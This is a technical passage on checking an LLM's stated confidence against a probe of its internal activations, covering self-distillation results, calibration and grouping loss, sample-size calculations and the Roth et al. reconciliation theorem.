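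Training can also fail. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to state its accuracy over ten replies, on a scale from 5 to 95 percent. Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli trained only on questions for which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. The AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 points. Nearly all the questions used in training had targets near 95 percent, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95. These targets came from graded answers and not from a probe, but the same problem could affect any method that trains a model to state target confidences.

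Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the original plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774 on new questions. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidences stayed at chance (0.501), so the improvement came from the confidence targets. But the retrained model stated only two values, 5 percent and 95 percent. It was right 22.3 percent of the time when it stated 5 percent and 77.1 percent of the time when it stated 95 percent, so both values were off by about 17 to 18 points. The model had learned to sort its answers into two groups, probably because it had got 85 percent of the training questions either always right or always wrong.

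Cacioli's follow-up, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), uses a probe's values as training targets for eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In models with up to 32 billion parameters, the stated confidence recovered 91 to 115 percent of the probe's discrimination. The reported ECE of 0.042 was measured after Platt scaling, which suggests that learning to rank answers like the probe didn't fully correct the scale of the stated confidence.

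### Why this agreement is weak evidence

After self-distillation, a stated confidence of 70 percent mainly shows that the probe would have returned about 0.70. If the probe is calibrated on similar questions, the 70 percent is more trustworthy than the confidence the model stated before self-distillation. But checking it against the same probe gives almost no new information, because the training made the two agree.

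In Xi and colleagues' results, how well a model's stated confidence agreed with the probe depended largely on the labels used to train the model. Across TriviaQA questions, the stated confidence of a model trained on the probe's values correlated at 0.91 with the probe and 0.77 with the original model's stated confidence. For a model trained in the same way on the original stated confidences, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.82.

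In one of their training examples, the question is which UK city was the first European City of Culture. Qwen answered York with a confidence of 85, but the right answer is Glasgow. The probe returned 0.665, so the confidence in the edited reply is 66. Before the edit, the gap of 18 points between the two numbers was a small hint that the answer needed checking. The edit removed that gap but left the wrong answer in place.

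The earlier calculation for combining probes at two layers shows how much this loses. If half of all answers are right, a calibrated probe and a calibrated stated confidence that both give 0.70 combine to 0.84 when their evidence is independent, but only to 0.70 when one is a copy of the other. Real cases fall between these values even before such training, but training the stated confidence to copy the probe moves the combined probability towards 0.70.

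Disagreement between the two numbers also becomes less useful. On the quarter of TriviaQA questions where Qwen was originally most overconfident compared with the probe, the trained model's stated confidence still differed from the probe's value by 0.16 on average. Much of that gap probably reflects imperfect copying, so it is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. With steering, too, a gap may only mean that the chosen strength missed its target.

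Training the model's stated confidence on whether its answers were right avoids copying the probe. *Rewarding Doubt* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning. Its reward is based on the logarithmic scoring rule, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, as with the log loss for probes. If the probe is kept out of this training, it can serve as a separate check on the stated confidence. The two numbers could still share some errors, because the model may draw on the same internal signal as the probe, and a grader that marks some wrong answers as right would distort both.

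## How to check a stated 70 percent, step by step

A probe that wasn't used to train a model's stated confidence can help check a stated 70 percent, but neither number is enough to confirm the other. Only known outcomes can show which is more accurate, so most of the work is collecting and grading answers.

### The procedure

1. Write down the event, such as "this reply is right according to this grader". Freeze the prompt, the confidence scale, and the layer and token position that the probe reads.
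2. Collect graded answers to the kind of questions on which people will rely on the 70 percent, and re-grade a sample by hand.
3. Split the answers by question into three sets: one to train the probe, one to fit separate calibration maps for the probe and the stated number, and one for testing only.
4. From the test set, take all answers with a stated confidence near 70 percent, say from 65 to 75. Compare the share that are right with the average stated number, and then with the average of each calibrated number.
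5. Report how far the results move with the sample of questions, the layer and the wording of the prompt.

The hand check in step 2 can matter a lot. When Ghosh and colleagues had people review 200 automated grades, the reviewers disagreed with five. All five were correct mathematics answers that a program had marked wrong because of their formatting. The program had graded only about 50 of the 200 answers, so these errors lowered the measured accuracy on those answers by about ten percentage points.

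The same researchers split each set of 500 questions 60/20/20, which left 100 for testing. If a model states about 70 percent on one question in twenty, a test set of that size contains only five answers for checking that figure. They also ran a quick test for leaks by training a probe on the last prompt token before the first layer. That token is the same for every question, so the probe's AUROC should be near 0.5. It reached 0.634 for one combination of model and question set, which they dropped.

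Step 4 compares averages with outcomes because a correlation between two confidence signals can be misleading. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities for 30 models on eight classification tasks. It measured separately whether the two signals rise and fall together, whether their values are close, and whether stated confidence matches accuracy. Models trained to follow instructions had a slightly higher average correlation than base models (0.17 against 0.12, a difference that could be chance), but their stated confidence had a clearly worse ECE (0.29 against 0.19). The two signals correlated at 0.48 when averaged within each combination of task, model and prompt, but at only 0.135 across individual answers.

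The sampling range in step 5 comes from resampling the questions as described earlier, keeping all replies to a question together. The layer range comes from repeating the calculation with every layer that did about as well on validation questions, and the prompt range comes from the paraphrase procedure described earlier. In the running example, the probability of 0.65 might have a sampling interval of 0.56 to 0.73, a range of 0.61 to 0.69 across layers and a range of 0.48 to 0.69 across wordings. Reporting all three is better than merging them, because more labels would narrow the sampling interval but might not narrow the other two.

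### Two calibrated numbers can differ on every answer

Here are two invented results for 200 test answers, all stated at 70 percent. The probe divides them into two groups of 100.

| Case | Stated | Probe | Right, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, one half | 0.70 | 0.90 | 90 |
| A, other half | 0.70 | 0.50 | 50 |
| B, one half | 0.70 | 0.60 | 60 |
| B, other half | 0.70 | 0.44 | 44 |

In case A, 140 of the 200 answers are right, so the stated 70 percent is calibrated. The probe is calibrated too, since 90 percent of the answers it scores at 0.90 are right, as are 50 percent of those it scores at 0.50. Yet the probe's score and the stated confidence differ by 20 percentage points on every answer. The probe is more informative, with a Brier score of 0.17 against 0.21 for the stated confidence.

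To check whether such a lead is luck, one can subtract one squared error from the other for each answer and calculate a confidence interval for the average difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison for two models tested on the same questions, and it works equally well for two confidence signals. In case A, the 95 percent interval for the probe's lead of 0.04 is about 0.02 to 0.06. Treating the two Brier scores as separate samples would widen it to between 0.00 and 0.08.

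The stated number in case A has grouping loss, because it gives one value to answers with different chances of being right. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, show that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated, make the best possible yes-or-no decisions, and still give the wrong probability in every case. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found a real example of grouping loss when they asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people. A confidence score based on the consistency of the model's answers looked well calibrated overall, but it was satisfactory for Americans and French people and badly wrong for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

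The probe may have grouping loss as well. The 100 answers it scores at 0.50 could be 50 that were certain to be right and 50 that were certain to be wrong, and its calibration would look the same.

In case B, only 104 of the 200 answers are right, or 52 percent. Miller's formula for the standard error of a share y among n independent answers is

standard error = √(y(1 − y)/n)

This gives a standard error of 0.035 here, and 1.96 standard errors either way give a 95 percent interval of about 45 to 59 percent. The interval excludes 70, so the stated number was miscalibrated. Counting is enough to show that, without a probe. The probe adds the split into 0.60 and 0.44, but the evidence for the split is weaker, since the interval for the 16-point difference between the two halves runs from about 2 to 30 points.

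The simple formula is unreliable for small groups and for shares near 0 or 100 percent. If 20 out of 20 answers are right, the formula gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives about 84 to 100 percent.

### How many outcomes it takes

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a formula for planning such a test. To tell a true rate p₁ from a claimed rate p₀, the number of outcomes should be at least

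N = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80 percent power. With p₀ = 0.70, the formula gives these numbers:

| True rate | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | 676 |
| 60% | 172 |
| 50% | 44 |
| 45% | 28 |

It therefore takes about 170 outcomes to tell 60 percent from 70 percent, or 182 with the correction that NIST recommends for counts. Even then, one check in five would miss the difference. By the same formula, about 17 independent outcomes would detect an error as large as the one in the forecasting study, where forecasts stated at 75 percent came true 44 percent of the time.

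These numbers assume independent outcomes, but several replies to the same question aren't independent. Miller gives an example from MGSM, a test of 250 math problems, each written in ten languages. Accounting for the repeated problems made the standard error 1.88 times as large. The required sample grows with the square of that factor, so 172 outcomes would become about 610.

If one answer in twenty has a stated confidence near 70 percent, finding 172 of them takes about 3,440 answers. Someone checking only the 70 percent can avoid most of the grading by first selecting answers by their stated confidence. This doesn't bias the result, because the claim is about answers with that stated confidence, but selecting answers that look suspicious would.

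Checking many stated values raises the risk of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 40 percent chance of wrongly rejecting at least one calibrated value. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes standard corrections for multiple tests and calculates sample sizes and clustered standard errors.

A full calibration curve needs more data than a check at one value. Medical statisticians have studied this for models that predict patients' outcomes. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows 100 simulated calibration curves for a covid-19 model, each from 100 patients. The curves vary even though the model's predictions are correct in the simulation. *External validation of clinical prediction models* finds that even 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it can be too few to estimate calibration precisely.

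### Why one answer can't settle it

Suppose the model states 0.70 for an answer, a calibrated probe gives 0.45, and the answer turns out to be right. Someone who thought both numbers equally credible beforehand should now give the 0.70 a 61 percent chance of being the better number and the 0.45 a 39 percent chance. If the answer had been wrong, the chance for the 0.70 would have dropped to 35 percent. Either way, one outcome is only weak evidence about which number was better.

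*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) uses rain to illustrate a deeper difficulty. Perhaps every day has a 50 percent chance of rain. Or perhaps, before time began, God picked half the days at random and made rain certain on those and impossible on the rest. Weather records would look the same in both cases, so they can't reveal the probability of rain on a single day.

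One can measure how often an outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, but each case belongs to many groups. An AI's claim about an experimental effect might belong to its claims stated at 70 percent, its claims about small samples, and its claims in chemistry. Those groups may have success rates of 70, 40 and 55 percent, and the data don't determine which rate applies to this claim. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

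### When two predictors keep disagreeing

Roth and colleagues proved that data can still limit how long two predictors disagree. Suppose they differ by more than ε on a share α of all cases. If we split those cases by which predictor gives the higher number, one group must contain at least half of them, or at least α/2 of all cases. Within that group, the predictors' averages differ by more than ε, so the true rate must be at least ε/2 from one of them. With enough outcomes from the group, we can find out which predictor is wrong.

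The same outcomes show how to improve it. If the predictor is too low by Δ on average across the group, adding Δ to its output there lowers its Brier score by

share of cases in the group × Δ²

Each correction lowers the Brier score of the predictor with the larger error by at least αε²/8. One then looks for disagreements again and repeats the correction. Brier scores can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop. It stops only when the predictors differ by more than ε on less than a fraction α of cases.

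In case A, the stated 70 percent is calibrated over all 200 answers, but this procedure shows that it is wrong for both groups the probe picks out. Where the probe gives 0.90, the stated number is 20 points too low, and adding 0.20 lowers its Brier score by 0.5 × 0.2², or 0.02. Where the probe gives 0.50, subtracting 0.20 lowers the score by another 0.02. The corrected numbers then match the probe's and have the same Brier score, 0.17.

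The theorem applies only if both predictors estimate the same yes-or-no event for the same cases and their users accept the same outcome data. The cases must be a random sample from the population of interest, and neither predictor can have been trained on them. Here, that also rules out the answers used to fit the calibration maps. The predictors must disagree often enough for the disagreements to be measured. The corrected predictor must also be free to take a new form, since a corrected probe would no longer be linear, and a corrected stated number would depend on the probe as well as on what the model wrote.

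The guarantee can require a lot of data. The number of cases needed grows in proportion to 1/(α³ε²), ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, that expression equals 25,000, while measuring the success rate of one group containing a tenth of the cases takes on the order of 250.

The procedure seems to be much faster in practice than the theory guarantees. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran it 4,517 times on pairs of predictors for outcomes such as income, credit risk and reoffending. In some pairs, the two predictors were trained on different people or on different facts about the same people. They trained the predictors on 60 percent of each dataset, reconciled them on 20 percent and tested them on the rest. Every run finished within seven rounds, although the theorem allowed at least 344. Disagreements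 of more than 20 points nearly always vanished. The datasets were all tables, but the procedure uses only predictions and outcomes, so it should also run on a probe's predictions and an AI's stated confidence.

Roth and colleagues stress that the theorem guarantees only that the predictors will mostly agree, which doesn't make them correct. If both share a misconception, they have no disagreement to reconcile, and the error remains. Some disagreements will also remain, and agreement elsewhere doesn't help the people or claims affected. Roth and colleagues suggest spending more effort on those cases, for example by passing them to a panel of experts, which is practical because there are few of them.

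Older work on disagreement assumes predictors with different information. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners with the same starting beliefs can't disagree once their estimates are common knowledge. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces the ideal reasoning with conditions on calibration, and *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) studies predictors that each see different features. Agreement can still leave information unused. If two people each see a different one of two flipped fair coins and estimate the chance that the coins match, both will immediately agree on 50 percent, even though they could determine the answer by combining what they saw.

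### What a gap of 0.70 against 0.45 may mean

Suppose a model's stated confidence is 0.70 for a group of answers from a new set of questions, while a probe calibrated on an older set gives those answers an average probability of 0.45. This gap has at least five possible explanations, and the tests below distinguish between them.

| Explanation | Share of these answers that are right | Test that separates it |
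|---|---|---|
| Different event | Depends on the event | Each number matches the outcomes for its own event |
| Misreport | About 45% | At a fixed probe value, the stated number doesn't predict correctness |
| Different information | Often between 45% and 70% | At a fixed probe value, the stated number still predicts correctness, and vice versa |
| Shifted base rate | Near 70% if the shift explains the whole gap | One change to the map's constant corrects the probe at every score |
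| Probe error | Not 45%, and possibly near 70% | Changing the constant doesn't correct the probe |

**Different event.** This explanation is the easiest to check, because the first step is to look up what the probe's labels record and when the probe reads the activations. Both numbers can be accurate if the probe estimates the model's chances on the question and the model's stated confidence refers to a solution it has already checked, as in the earlier equations example. The probe may also have learned to predict something other than correctness, such as the inserted errors in the arithmetic test by Goel and colleagues.

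If both numbers concern the same event, the next step is to grade the answers. About 28 independent outcomes are enough to tell 45 percent from 70 percent with the usual statistical power. An intermediate rate such as 58 percent takes more outcomes to establish and may mean that several explanations apply at once.

If about 45 percent of the answers are right, the stated 70 percent was a misreport and was too high. To test whether the stated number adds any information beyond the probe value, you can take all answers with a probe value near 0.45 and group them by stated confidence. If they are right 45 percent of the time whether the model stated 0.50, 0.70 or 0.90, the stated number adds no information at that probe value.

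This shows that the stated number is wrong, but not that the model had a better estimate and failed to state it. If a classifier that sees only the question's words also returns 0.45, the probe may have learned only which questions are hard. You can test this further by changing how you ask for confidence while keeping the answer fixed. Miao and Ungar asked the same questions under 11 framings that called for different levels of confidence. For the questions they used to build their steering vector, the stated number was above 0.75 under some framings and below 0.25 under others. If the number moves that much while the answer stays the same, it depends heavily on how the model reports its confidence.

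The probe and the model's stated confidence may contain different information. Suppose that, among answers with a probe value near 0.45, 35 percent are right when the model states 0.50, 50 percent when it states 0.70 and 65 percent when it states 0.90. The stated confidence then adds information that the probe lacks. If the probe also separates right from wrong among answers with the same stated confidence, it adds information too, and a logistic regression on both numbers, fitted on labelled answers, would give a better estimate than either alone.

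Removing evidence from the prompt can help show which evidence affects both the stated probability and the probe's output. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the forecasting model's prompts one at a time, and in other tests added a misleading article. A probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84 percent of 1,792 cases, so both seem to depend on much of the same evidence. If removing an article changes the stated probability but not the probe's output, that article may well contain information the probe lacks.

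**Shifted base rate.** If about 70 percent of the answers are right, the probe's value of 0.45 was too low. A rise in the base rate from 50 to 74 percent would explain it, because that multiplies all the odds by 2.85 and turns 0.45 into 0.70. The same correction turns a probe value of 0.20 into 0.42 and a value of 0.80 into 0.92. To test this explanation, one can grade new answers with probe values of 0.20 and 0.80 and see whether about 42 and 92 percent of them, respectively, are right.

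**Probe error.** If the constant that corrects 0.45 makes the other values worse, the base rate isn't the whole explanation. A low AUROC on the new questions means the probe needs retraining. If the AUROC is high, a new calibration map may be enough.

A cutoff is a poor way to sort answers into these explanations. Ghosh and colleagues compared calibrated stated confidence with self-consistency, classifying each as high or low using a cutoff of 0.5. Of 831 answers, 90 appeared too hesitant and only nine too confident. But in most sets of questions, calibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.5, so the model had little chance to appear too confident. The average difference between the two signals was less than one point. Comparing the size of the gap with the outcomes avoids this problem because it treats 0.49 and 0.51 as nearly the same.
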